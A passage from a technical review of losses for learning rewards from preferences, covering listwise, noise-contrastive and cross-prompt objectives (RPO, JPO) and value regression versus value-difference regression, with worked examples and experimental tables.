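| Press a button | 5 | 26% | 7% |

The whole-ranking loss did better in three of the nine comparisons, but none of the nine differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Katkuri and colleagues emphasize the last row, where the p-value was 0.045 before correction and 0.405 after. Each setting had only five runs, and success rates varied widely from run to run, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. It also measured whether the robot completed its task, not how close the learned reward was to the true one.

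Surprisingly, the larger rankings did not clearly help. A baseline that used the same number of judgments but compared only two images at a time succeeded 89%, 39% and 38% of the time on the three tasks. Katkuri and colleagues also cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which longer rankings improved efficiency in theory, but splitting the rankings outperformed Plackett-Luce in practice.

### Classifying each response separately

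Binary noise-contrastive estimation replaces the choice among candidates with a separate yes-or-no question about each one. The classifier looks at a single response and estimates the probability that it came from the preferred distribution rather than from a distribution of alternatives, called noise. With equal numbers of both, the loss for one preferred response y₊ and one noise response y₋ is

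−log σ(s(x, y₊)) − log σ(−s(x, y₋)),

where s is the score. Adding a constant to both scores now changes the loss, because it makes the classifier more confident that both responses are preferred. The best score is the log ratio of the two distributions, as it was for Bradley-Terry, but without a free offset.

Fixing the offset requires a model flexible enough to produce the right level for every prompt. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) studies this requirement for models of the form p(y|x) = exp(s(x, y))/Z(x), where Z(x) is the normalizer for input x. Ma and Collins call the InfoNCE-style objective "ranking", although it only trains the model to pick the true output from a set that also contains K noise samples. They proved that its estimates converge to the right probabilities for any K, even when Z(x) varies between inputs.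 The binary objective is guaranteed to do so only if Z(x) is constant or the score can absorb the variation in Z(x).

Their counterexample has two equally common inputs and two possible outputs. One parameter sets the score of output y₁ for input x₁, and a second parameter sets the other three scores. At the true parameter values, the first exponentiated score is 1 and the other three are each 3, so the normalizers are 1 + 3 = 4 for x₁ and 3 + 3 = 6 for x₂. The true probability of y₁ given x₁ is therefore 1/4.

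The binary objective fits each output's actual probability. The three outputs that share a parameter have probabilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, so their fitted value is the average, 7/12. The estimated odds of y₁ against y₂ for x₁ are then 1/4 to 7/12, or 3 to 7, but the correct odds are 1 to 3. This makes the estimated probability of y₁ 0.30 instead of 0.25, and more data will not correct the error. The ranking objective uses only the ratio between the outputs' probabilities and estimates the probability correctly.

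Ma and Collins confirmed the problem in simulations with 16,000 examples and 32 noise samples per example. As the number of inputs rose from 100 to 400, the binary method's KL divergence from the true distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.26. Adding a separate constant for every input made the binary method consistent again, but its error still grew with the number of inputs because there were more constants to estimate. The ranking method's error did not depend on the number of inputs.

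On real text, the binary objective often did better. Ma and Collins trained neural language models of three sizes and measured perplexity, where lower values mean better predictions. With 1,600 noise samples, the largest model had a perplexity of 75.9 with the binary objective and 77.5 with the ranking objective. They suggest that the network was flexible enough to keep the normalizer nearly constant. Adding a penalty that encouraged a constant normalizer lowered perplexity to 75.0 with the ranking objective and 75.7 with the binary one. Constraining the normalizer can therefore help a flexible model learn from limited data, even where the ranking objective has the stronger guarantee.

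### Noise-contrastive losses for language models

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, adapted both objectives to language models. Their training data contain K responses to each prompt, each with a numerical rating rᵢ. They convert the ratings into target probabilities

tᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α),

where the temperature α controls how strongly the targets favor the top response. Writing r̂ᵢ for the model's implicit reward, the two losses are

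InfoNCA: −Σᵢ tᵢ log[exp(r̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(r̂ⱼ)]

NCA: −Σᵢ [tᵢ log σ(r̂ᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−r̂ᵢ)].

InfoNCA becomes DPO when there are two responses and α is close to zero, because the target for the better response is then 1. With a larger α, the gaps between ratings determine the gaps between learned rewards. Ratings of 3, 1 and 0 with α = 1 give targets of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Many labelers picking their favorite from a, b and c would produce the same proportions, so one set of ratings replaces many repeated labels. The recovered reward is r/α plus an offset that depends only on the prompt, where r is the rating. If the rating scale stretches or compresses the true differences in quality, the learned reward will too.

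NCA recovers the same distances and also fixes the offset, but not at its true value. If the reference model gives equal probability to the responses to each prompt, the NCA scores for a, b and c are 0.93, −1.07 and −2.07, and those for d and e are 0.38 and −0.62. Response a scores above d, although d's true reward is twice as large. The targets depend only on differences between ratings for the same prompt, so adding 10 to both ratings for d and e would not change their scores. Converting the ratings to targets therefore discards any information they contain about how prompts differ.

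Chen and colleagues tested the losses with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has four GPT-4-rated responses per prompt. GPT-4 judged both MT-Bench, which gives a score out of 10, and AlpacaEval, which gives a win rate. The last column shows human comparisons of each model's answers with those of the standard DPO model.

| Loss | Data used from each prompt | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Human win rate against DPO |
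|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Best response and one other | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50% |
| DPO | Best response paired with each other one | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| DPO | All six pairs | 7.38 | 90.3% | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | Four responses with ratings | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
| NCA | Four responses with ratings | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Extra responses alone made little difference to DPO's MT-Bench score. With ratings but only two responses per prompt, InfoNCA scored 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, close to standard DPO. Its clearest gains on the automatic tests came from using four responses and their ratings together. None of the baselines compares all four responses jointly using only their order, so the results do not separate the effect of the joint loss from that of the ratings. The tests also measure answer quality, not whether the implicit reward matches the true one.

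A second experiment gave NCA and DPO the same preference pairs, without ratings, from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning problems. Averaged over reasoning, coding and mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 24.5% before training, 25.5% after DPO and 35.7% after NCA. A larger model scored 56.3% before training, 50.1% after DPO and 57.9% after NCA. NCA's advantage over DPO here comes from the form of the loss. Chen and colleagues attribute it to NCA raising the probability of the preferred responses, which DPO lowered.

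For a single labeled pair, the NCA loss is lowest when the preferred response has an implicit reward of log 2, or 0.69, and the rejected one has an implicit reward of minus infinity. NCA therefore keeps the preferred response's implicit reward from falling but does not limit the margin between the two responses, so better reasoning performance does not imply better recovery of the underlying reward.

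With many noisy labels, the scores are finite, but the gaps between them can be wrong. If each response has its own score and is compared with each of the others equally often, the best NCA score is log(2q), where q is the response's share of wins. For a, b and c, this gives 0.61, −0.16 and −1.15. The gap is 0.77 between a and b and 0.99 between b and c, but the true gaps are 2 and 1. As with the win-or-loss classifiers described earlier, a response's score depends on its opponents because the loss evaluates each response separately.

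### Comparing a preferred set with a rejected set

Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), by Gupta and colleagues, contrasts a whole set of preferred responses with a set of rejected ones. Its loss is

−log[Σ_{y in preferred set} exp(r̂(x, y)) / Σ_{all y} exp(r̂(x, y))],

where r̂ is again the implicit reward. With one response in each set, this is DPO. With one preferred response and several rejected ones, it has the same form as InfoNCE.

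When several responses are preferred, the loss depends on their scores only through their combined total. If a and b are both in the preferred set, swapping their scores leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not determine which is better. If the preferred and rejected sets for a prompt are always the same, the loss also keeps falling as the gap between the two sets grows. Recovering the order within a set would require the sets to vary, for example because labelers use different cutoffs for what counts as preferred.

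A weighted version puts responses rated above the prompt's average in the preferred set. Inside the loss, it adds a multiple of each rating's distance from the average to that response's score. If a, b and c are rated 3, 1 and 0, the average is 1.33, so a is preferred and b and c are rejected. If all three implicit rewards start at zero and the multiple is 1, the first training step pushes c down by 0.36 and b by 0.13, instead of 0.33 each without weighting. The ratings affect how hard training pushes each response, but do not give the scores a finite target.

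Gupta and colleagues report that MPO improves on the best previous method by up to about 17.5% in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers. They also show that MPO produces larger reward margins than other losses during training. Larger margins are not evidence that MPO recovers the underlying reward, since doubling every true reward would also double the margins.

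*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matches a full target distribution, as InfoNCA does, but builds it from several criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. Average accuracy across six benchmarks rose from 58.4% with DPO to 63.3% with the listwise loss for Llama 3 8B, and from 60.5% to 61.5% for Qwen2 7B. The listwise loss used separate preferences for each criterion, whereas DPO used binary labels, so the extra information may explain some or all of the gain.

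### Separating the list from the scores

A 2026 experiment on image models comes closer to separating the two causes. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, argue that a listwise loss with numerical scores preserves "reward spacing" better than pairwise objectives. Their method, Diffusion LAIR, takes N images for one prompt, converts their scores into softmax probabilities pᵢ and minimizes

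−Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1/N) sᵢ + (λ/N) Σᵢ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is the implicit reward of image i and λ controls the penalty on large rewards. The optimum is sᵢ = N(pᵢ − 1/N)/(2λ).

This optimum is finite and has the right order, but its spacing follows the probabilities instead of the scores. With scores of 3, 1 and 0 and a softmax temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The gap between a and b is then ten times the gap between b and c, instead of twice. A temperature of 10 would bring the ratio down to 2.3. LAIR therefore approximately preserves the spacing only when the temperature is high relative to the differences in score. The optimum is finite because of the squared penalty, and would also be finite with two images.

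Wang and colleagues removed parts of the score information to see how much each contributed. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and rated its images with PickScore, the reward model that supplied the training scores, and with ImageReward, a separate reward model. Diffusion-DPO is the image version of DPO, and RankDPO is an earlier method that uses rankings.

| Training method | Information used | PickScore | ImageReward |
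|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO | Human preference pairs | 21.50 | 0.35 |
| RankDPO | Order of the list | 21.64 | 0.40 |
| LAIR, ranks only | Order of the list | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| LAIR, winner only | Best image in the list | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| LAIR, full scores | Order and distances | 21.99 | 0.81 |

Identifying only the best image in each list produced 92% of the full method's improvement in PickScore over the untrained model and 95% of its improvement in ImageReward. The remaining scores contributed the other 5% to 8%. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that identifying the best image accounts for much of the gain and that the distances add a further benefit.

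The full version did better than the rank-only version, but the distances may explain less of that gap than its size suggests. The winner-only version also did better than the rank-only one, even though a ranking contains strictly more information than its first place. The versions must therefore differ in something besides information, most likely in how strongly training concentrates on the top image.

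LAIR differs from Diffusion-DPO in even more ways. Diffusion-DPO learned from pairwise human choices, while LAIR learned from PickScore's ratings of longer lists, and PickScore was also one of the evaluation metrics. LAIR's higher ImageReward scores show that the improvement was not limited to PickScore. But no test compared the spacing of the learned implicit rewards with that of the original scores, so the claim about spacing rests only on the argument.

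### When the softmax assumption fails

In *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), Erol, Evren and colleagues describe InfoNCE as a choice in which each candidate's score receives independent random noise and the highest total wins. A softmax gives the exact choice probabilities when the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two of these noise terms follows the logistic distribution assumed in the Bradley-Terry model.

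The wrong noise does more damage as the number of candidates grows, because the winner then depends on rare, extreme values. Suppose the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and one response is 1 unit better than all its competitors, which are equally good. The softmax would infer a different gap for each number of competitors:

| Competitors | Probability that the best response wins | Gap inferred by the softmax |
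|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.15 |
| 9 | 0.34 | 1.54 |
| 99 | 0.08 | 2.19 |

The responses are equally far apart in every row, so a different temperature for each number of candidates would roughly correct the error. But Erol and colleagues show that a ceiling on the scores can cause a problem that no temperature can fix. In representation learning, scores are often cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 1. The softmax treats a step from 0.90 to 0.95 the same as a step from 0.80 to 0.85, even though the first closes half the remaining distance to 1 and the second closes only a quarter.

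The highest similarities between non-matching images in a trained network had an estimated tail parameter of −0.39. A negative value indicates a finite upper limit, whereas the softmax corresponds to zero. The corrected loss, WEINCE, mixes the usual softmax scores with a term based on the distance to that limit. It improved results on five image benchmarks and on sentence embeddings without adding trainable parameters.

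Erol and colleagues tested learned representations, not reward models, and an explicit reward model's scores usually have no ceiling. The dependence on the number of candidates could still affect preference data. A developer can check by asking labelers to choose from smaller and larger sets that include the same responses. If the recovered gaps change with the size of the set, the softmax does not describe how the labelers choose.

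## Contrasting responses to different prompts

A loss can compare responses to different prompts using two kinds of data. A developer can construct comparisons from ordinary preference pairs by treating the winner of one pair as better than the loser of another, or collect cross-prompt labels by showing annotators two prompts with one response to each and asking which response is better. Both methods produce comparisons such as a against e in the running example, but only cross-prompt labels contain information about how rewards for different prompts compare.

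### Manufactured comparisons

The best-known loss built on manufactured comparisons is Relative Preference Optimization (RPO). It takes a batch of M preference pairs and arranges them in a matrix, with a row for each preferred response and a column for each rejected one. If the batch contains the pairs a over b and d over e, the true margins in the matrix are:

| | Rejected: b | Rejected: e |
|---|---|---|
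| **Preferred: a** | 2 | −2 |
| **Preferred: d** | 5 | 1 |

DPO trains only on the diagonal cells, where both responses answer the same prompt. RPO trains on all M² cells and assumes that the row's response is better in each, which is false in the top right cell.

RPO gives more weight to cells whose prompts are similar. An embedding model turns each prompt into a vector, and the distance dᵢⱼ between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The weight is

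ωᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ/τ),

so each row's weights add up to 1, and a lower temperature τ concentrates them on the most similar prompts. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the loss is

−(1/M²) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ(ωᵢⱼ [r̂(xᵢ, preferred response i) − r̂(xⱼ, rejected response j)]).

The method also works on unpaired data, where the preferred and rejected responses answer different prompts and the matrix has no diagonal of real comparisons.

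Unrelated prompts have more influence than this description suggests. The main experiments used a τ of 0.5 and eight pairs per matrix. If all eight prompts are unrelated, with a distance of 1 between them, the real comparison in each row gets a weight of 0.51, and the seven manufactured ones get 0.07 each, or 0.49 in total.

### The missing log Z(x)

The implicit reward equals the true reward minus β log Z(x). Within a pair this term cancels, but between prompts it does not. The correct margin for a manufactured comparison is

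r̂(xᵢ, yᵢ) − r̂(xⱼ, yⱼ) + β[log Z(xᵢ) − log Z(xⱼ)],

and RPO drops the part in square brackets. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, log Z is 2.07 for prompt 1 and 5.62 for prompt 2. Under the optimal policy, a has an implicit reward of 0.93 and e has −0.62, a margin of 1.55 in favor of a. Adding 2.07 − 5.62 gives the true margin of −2.

*Relative Preference Optimization* defends the omission by assuming that similar prompts have similar values of Z, and that the weights suppress comparisons between prompts whose values differ. It also lists the assumption of a constant Z(x) as a limitation of the method. But prompts with similar wording can have different values of Z. Changing one word can turn an easy mathematics problem into a hard one, and the reference model may then go from mostly good answers to mostly bad ones.

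There is a more charitable reading. Without log Z(x), the score measures how good a response is compared with what the reference model tends to produce for that prompt. By this standard a really is better than e, since a is the best response to its prompt and e is the worse response to its own. But some manufactured comparisons are wrong by either standard:

| Manufactured comparison | True margin | Implicit margin under the optimal policy |
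|---|---|---|
| a over e | −2 | 1.55 |
| b over e | −4 | −0.45 |
| d over b | 5 | 1.45 |
| d over c | 6 | 2.45 |

The second row arises whenever labelers prefer b to c and d to e, and both pairs are in the same batch. Training then pushes b above e, although the optimal policy puts e above b.

Suppose an explicit reward model learns from unlimited data consisting only of manufactured comparisons, all equally weighted. The preferred and rejected responses come from separate examples, so they are independent, and the result of Pukdee and colleagues for independent distributions applies. Each response then gets the same score as from the win-or-loss classifiers of Sun and colleagues, which depends only on the share of its own comparisons that it won.

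This model fixes each prompt's offset, but that offset is not evidence about the prompts because no labeler compared them. The model also distorts the gaps between responses to the same prompt, as those classifiers did. RPO mixes these comparisons with the real ones on the diagonal, which push toward the correct gaps, so its result would be a compromise between the distorted gaps and the correct ones.

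Placing the weight ω inside the sigmoid causes a further distortion. Because ω multiplies the margin, a comparison in which labelers prefer one response with probability p has its lowest loss at a margin of log(p/(1 − p))/ω. A weight of 0.51 therefore nearly doubles the target margin, and the weight depends on which other prompts are in the batch. *Diffusion-RPO* moves the weight outside the logarithm because this gave better results on images. There, the weight changes how much a comparison counts but not its target margin.

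### RPO's win rates

In the RPO experiments, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred responses in the test data, using 256 prompts per test. The training sets were HH-RLHF and a set of forum post summaries. The experiments also used AlpacaEval 2, which has its own 805 prompts, to test the Mistral model trained on HH-RLHF. One baseline, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it needs no pairs.

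| Method | HH-RLHF, Llama 2 7B | HH-RLHF, Llama 2 13B | HH-RLHF, Mistral 7B | Summaries, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.7% | 63.3% | 72.3% | 48.8% | 30.8% |
| KTO | 67.8% | 71.5% | 61.1% | 39.5% | 15.1% |
| RPO, unpaired | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.0% | 50.4% | 31.2% |
| RPO, paired | 68.8% | 72.7% | 78.5% | 50.0% | 38.9% |

Paired RPO beat DPO in every column, but some of the differences are small for the size of the test. On the summaries, it won three more comparisons out of 256. On HH-RLHF with Mistral 7B, it led by 16 comparisons, or 6.3 points, with greedy decoding, but by 1.8 points at a temperature of 0.3 and 2.7 points at 0.7. The eight-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 is harder to attribute to chance.

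RPO and DPO used the same preference labels, so the labels cannot explain RPO's gain. RPO also used prompt similarities from an embedding model, and these seem to matter. Giving every cell in the matrix the same weight lowered the win rate on HH-RLHF with Mistral 7B to 68.4%, below DPO's 72.3%. Putting 80% of the weight on the real comparisons and spreading the rest evenly gave 69.9%. When the weights reflected similarity, larger matrices also helped, and the win rate rose from 71.5% with two pairs per processor to 78.5% with eight.

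Part of the gain could come from a lower effective β, because a weight of 0.51 on a real comparison has the same effect inside the sigmoid as halving β. DPO's win rate rose from 58.6% to 72.3% as β fell from 0.8 to 0.1, the lowest value tested. A DPO run with β at about 0.05 would have been a useful control. Lowering β cannot explain the whole gain, though, because equal weights, which shrink the real comparisons even more, did worse than DPO.

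These tests measure which model writes answers that GPT-4 prefers, not whether the loss recovers the underlying reward. A loss could teach a model to misrank responses to different prompts and still do well on these tests, because a deployed model only chooses among responses to a given prompt.

The later evidence for manufactured comparisons is thin. *Diffusion-RPO* reports better results than the image version of DPO on two Stable Diffusion models, but four of its five authors also worked on RPO. The paper also introduces a test called style alignment, in which the preferred training images have a given style, such as Van Gogh's. This test is unusually favorable to the method, because if all the preferred images have the style and no rejected image does, every manufactured comparison is true, whatever the prompts.

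Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), a separate group, tried something similar on text in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. They paired preferred responses from UltraFeedback with rejected responses to other prompts and trained Mistral 7B with a different loss. The resulting model beat DPO by 1.8 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, after correction for length. This supports the general idea but does not replicate RPO.

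### Asking for comparisons across prompts

Unlike manufactured labels, real cross-prompt labels can determine the reward margin between responses to different prompts. If many labelers compare a with e and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the share who choose e gives the true margin of 2, just as it would for two responses to one prompt. Combined with the comparisons within each prompt, this margin puts all five responses on a single scale. The loss is still Bradley-Terry, applied to responses to two prompts instead of one, so the improvement comes entirely from the data.

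Sun and colleagues recommend such labels for a different reason, which is that they should contain fewer mistakes. Their argument has three steps:

1. Annotators are more likely to choose correctly when two responses are further apart in reward.
2. Two responses to the same prompt differ only because of variation within that prompt. Responses to different prompts also differ because some prompts get better responses on average.
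3. The expected gap is therefore larger across prompts, and so is the expected share of correct labels.

Suppose rewards within each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the prompts' average rewards are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average gap between two responses' rewards is then 1.13 within a prompt and 1.60 across prompts. Labelers who follow the Bradley-Terry model would choose correctly 72.5% of the time within a prompt and 77.8% across prompts. Sun and colleagues prove that average accuracy is higher across prompts for any symmetric, single-peaked distribution of rewards, provided that accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

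Labels with fewer mistakes can carry less information about the size of a margin. A label's information about a margin is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the better response, so it shrinks as the choice becomes obvious. If the gaps within each prompt are already known, about 950 labels comparing a with e would be enough to estimate the difference between the two prompts with a standard error of 0.1. Comparing c with d, which are 6 points apart, would take about 40,500 labels, even though 99.8% of them would be correct.

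Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, make the same point with chess. A match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. For a reward model that computes scores as a weighted sum of features φ, the information in a set of comparisons is

Σ p(1 − p) (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ.

A comparison is useful when its outcome is uncertain and the two responses have very different features. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in their features than responses to the same prompt, but the outcome of comparing them also tends to be more obvious.

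### Simulated annotators

Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt labels in the simulation described earlier, which treats a "golden" reward model as the true reward. This time, each set of 40,000 labeled pairs compared responses either to the same prompt or to randomly matched prompts.

Reward models trained on the cross-prompt labels picked better responses on both datasets. Sun and colleagues call the improvement substantial but show it only in charts. They found the same pattern on two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

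To find where the gain came from, they had the golden model score ten responses to each prompt and then built two artificial datasets. In the first dataset, each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses, which are close in quality. Reward models trained on same-prompt labels often failed to improve the choice of response at all, and cross-prompt labels helped greatly. In the second dataset, each same-prompt pair consisted of the best and worst responses. Cross-prompt labels had a smaller advantage here but did no evident harm.

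Across all settings, the gain was larger when same-prompt responses were closer in reward, which fits the argument about label mistakes. Randomly chosen responses were almost as close in reward as the middle-ranked ones, so the gain may be large for ordinary preference datasets. It is probably smaller for developers whose labelers already compare very different responses to each prompt.

In a follow-up, Shen and colleagues measured order more directly, using the rank correlation between the learned and golden scores of 500 responses to the same prompt. They compared eight ways of choosing which pairs to label, and with each one, cross-prompt labels made learning more efficient in most cases.

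The largest improvement came from labeling the pairs whose outcome the current model predicted with the least certainty. The explanation based on label mistakes fits this result poorly, because annotators make the most mistakes on pairs that look nearly equal. Wider coverage explains it better, since nearly equal responses to different prompts can have very different features, while nearly equal responses to the same prompt are often similar texts.

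Both simulations test how the model ranks responses to the same prompt, so neither shows whether it learned a scale shared across prompts. Both also rely on such a scale existing, since the golden model scores every response and the simulated annotator compares any two scores equally well, even across prompts. If developers trained the golden model on same-prompt pairs, its prompt offsets are arbitrary, and a reward model that reproduced them would only have recovered an artifact of that training.

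### Whether people can make the comparison

People may have no consistent way to compare responses to different prompts, such as a poem and a piece of code. Shen and colleagues reply that any two responses are comparable if people judge by a single numerical reward. They add that slightly rewording a prompt probably leaves the same responses helpful, so at least similar prompts should share a scale. They concede that the reward might vary too sharply between prompts for this to work. They also cite RPO as empirical support for cross-prompt annotation, but RPO collected no such annotations.

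Restricting labels to similar prompts would also lose some of the benefit. If two prompts get equally good responses on average, the expected gap between responses to different prompts is about the same as between responses to the same prompt. Chains of similar prompts could still connect distant topics, but errors would add up along each chain.

Bansal and colleagues collected 2,000 comparisons from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, with two workers per comparison and ties allowed. When both responses answered the same prompt, the workers agreed 69% of the time on summaries of Reddit posts and 70.1% on helpfulness dialogues. When the prompts were randomly matched, they agreed 62% and 68.8% of the time, respectively. People can therefore compare responses to different prompts fairly consistently, although they agree noticeably less often on summaries and slightly less often on dialogues.

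The cross-prompt comparisons also contained preferences that same-prompt labels miss. One worker had rejected a reply suggesting a bath for an itchy dog and, in another pair, a confused refusal to give a chili recipe. When asked to compare the two, the worker preferred the bath advice because it at least answered the question. When both responses had won their same-prompt pairs, or both had lost, annotators still chose between them in 71% of cases and called the rest ties.

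These data also allow a direct check of manufactured comparisons. Where one response had won its own pair and the other had lost, RPO would always treat the winner as better. Annotators, both people and ChatGPT, chose the loser 19% of the time and a tie 28% of the time. Excluding ties, the manufactured label would have been wrong about 27% of the time. Two people comparing responses to the same prompt disagree about as often, but with enough labels their disagreements can reveal the margin. The errors in manufactured comparisons depend partly on which opponent each response faced, so more data would not remove them. The prompts here were matched at random, so similarity weights might reduce these errors.

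Bansal and colleagues expect problems when two prompts call for different virtues, and they too suggest choosing pairs with similar prompts. A request for a fried rice recipe calls for a helpful reply, while a request for help stealing a neighbor's wifi calls for a harmless one, and annotators may simply favor one virtue over the other. The wording of the question also affects what the comparison measures. ChatGPT had to choose which of two responses better answered its respective instruction, so its choices reflect how well each response followed that instruction. A developer who wanted to know which response was more valuable overall would have to ask a different question.

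### Training a policy on cross-prompt labels

An explicit reward model can use cross-prompt labels without any change to its loss, but DPO would run into the missing log Z(x) again. The loss that Bansal and colleagues propose, Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), avoids this by replacing the probability of the response given the prompt with the joint probability of the prompt and the response. The score then becomes

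β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

The second term depends only on the prompt, so for two responses to the same prompt it cancels and JPO reduces to DPO.

For different prompts, this term can take the place of log Z(x). If prompt and response count as a single item, the optimal joint model is π_ref(x, y) exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z, with one constant Z for all prompts. Summing over the responses gives π(x) = π_ref(x) Z(x)/Z, so the term equals β log Z(x) minus a constant. With enough real cross-prompt labels, JPO could therefore recover the shared scale. As a side effect, the model learns to assign higher probability to prompts that get good responses. In the running example, if both prompts were equally likely at first, prompt 2 would become about 35 times as likely as prompt 1.

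Bansal and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on labels from ChatGPT, which also judged the results against reference answers. JPO used both same-prompt and cross-prompt labels, roughly twice as many as DPO used. Its win rate was 72.9% on summaries and 75.0% on dialogues, compared with 67.7% and 71.7% for DPO.

Bansal and colleagues also ran JPO on summaries with half of each kind of label, which matched DPO's total, and it reached 71.9%. Cross-prompt labels alone gave 71.7%. JPO's advantage on summaries therefore doesn't depend on having more labels. But KTO, which needs no comparisons between prompts, scored 71.4%, so much of the gain over DPO may have little to do with cross-prompt judgments. On dialogues, KTO did no better than DPO, so JPO's lead there is harder to explain without the extra labels. They did not check whether JPO's scores for different prompts matched annotators' cross-prompt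 preferences on new examples, which would have tested the shared scale directly.

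## Whether to learn how prompts differ in average score

Developers who have a numerical rating for every response don't need cross-prompt comparisons, because the ratings already show which prompts get better responses on average. They can fit a reward model to the ratings themselves, so that it learns each prompt's average, or to the differences between ratings for the same prompt, which discards the average, as every within-pair loss does. Two 2026 studies that seem to disagree about which works better tested different tasks. One tested choices among responses to a single prompt, and the other tested selection from a pool of responses to many prompts.

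### Ratings and rating differences

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues split the true reward into two parts:

r*(x, y) = f*(x, y) + b*(x).

The first part, f*, depends on the response, and the model is able to represent it. The second part, b*, is a prompt offset, which may be too irregular for the model to represent. The data contain several responses to each prompt, each with a noisy rating r. Value regression (VR) minimizes the average over all responses of

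(f(x, y) − r)².

Value-difference regression (VDR) minimizes the average over pairs of responses to the same prompt of

[(f(x, y) − f(x, y′)) − (r − r′)]².

Both ratings in a pair contain b*(x), so it cancels in their difference. VDR is a within-pair loss, but unlike the Bradley-Terry loss it uses the size of each difference, so we don't have to infer distances from how often labelers disagree.

The choice would hardly matter if the model could fit the ratings closely. If its errors on two responses are e₁ and e₂, the error in their margin is e₁ − e₂, whose square is at most 2e₁² + 2e₂². *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) similarly proves that a lower squared error on individual scores also lowers an upper bound on the error in pairwise preferences. The guarantee helps little when the model cannot represent b*, because the errors on individual scores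 then stay large.

In the running example, suppose the ratings equal the true rewards, and the model can use only one feature of a response, with values 3, 1 and 0 for a, b and c, and 1 and 0 for d and e. The true reward is then the feature plus an offset of 0 for prompt 1 and 5 for prompt 2. The model's score is w times the feature, plus one constant for all prompts. VDR gives w = 1, which makes every within-prompt gap correct. VR, weighting the five responses equally, gives w = 0.17, because the responses to prompt 2 have high ratings but low feature values. The gap between a and b shrinks from 2 to 0.33. If the ratings of d and e were 5 points higher, VR would give w = −0.67 and reverse the order of every within-prompt pair. A model with a separate constant for each prompt would avoid these errors.

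### When differences contain too little information

Lee and colleagues prove upper bounds on the squared error that remains after subtracting each prompt's average, so the bounds concern distances within a prompt. They first consider a model chosen from a finite list of scoring functions. The VR bound includes twice the misspecification error, the mean squared difference between the true reward and the closest function on the list. More data do not reduce this term. The VDR bound has no such term because b* does not appear in the loss.

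VDR also gains more from extra responses to the same prompts when rewards are large. Both error bounds include a term that grows with the largest possible reward. This term shrinks only with the number of prompts in the VR bound, but with the total number of responses in the VDR bound. Lee and colleagues construct a case in which, with enough prompts, VR almost certainly chooses a worse response for some of them, while VDR almost certainly chooses the best response for every prompt.

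For linear models, which score a response as a weighted sum of features, neither method is always better. VDR still removes the error caused by b*, but its estimates can vary more between datasets because it learns only from differences between features. One example in the paper has a single prompt and two possible responses, whose only feature is 1 or 2. If the second response makes up 1% of the data, every rating helps VR estimate the feature's weight, but VDR learns only from the 2% of pairs that contain both responses. VR's estimates can vary more when a feature describes the prompt and is rarely present, because VR must estimate that feature's weight from few examples, while VDR doesn't need it.

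Upper bounds alone cannot show which method has the smaller error, so Lee and colleagues also ran a simulation. Each prompt had eight possible responses, four with a positive value of one feature and four with a negative value. Only this feature affected the differences in true reward, and the better sign depended on the prompt. For each prompt, the data mostly contained responses with one sign. The researchers varied how often the other sign appeared and the size of b* relative to the rest of the reward. They fitted both methods to 200 prompts with eight rated responses each and measured regret, the average reward lost by choosing the highest-scoring response instead of the best one.

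The table gives VR's regret minus VDR's, so positive numbers favor VDR.

| Share of responses with the rarer sign | No b* | b* of size 0.25 | b* of size 0.5 | b* of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.8390 | −0.8330 | −0.8154 | −0.5686 |
| 2% | −0.0040 | 0.0014 | 0.0188 | 0.2485 |
| 10% | −0.0007 | 0.0033 | 0.0157 | 0.1978 |
| 50% | −0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0.0045 |

VR did better when b* was absent, and VDR did better once b* was large. When some prompts had responses of both signs, VR's advantage never exceeded 0.004, while VDR's reached 0.249. VDR failed badly only in the first row, where all responses to a prompt had the same sign, so comparisons within a prompt could not show which sign was better. VR could still learn this from the ratings because the shared sign varied from prompt to prompt.

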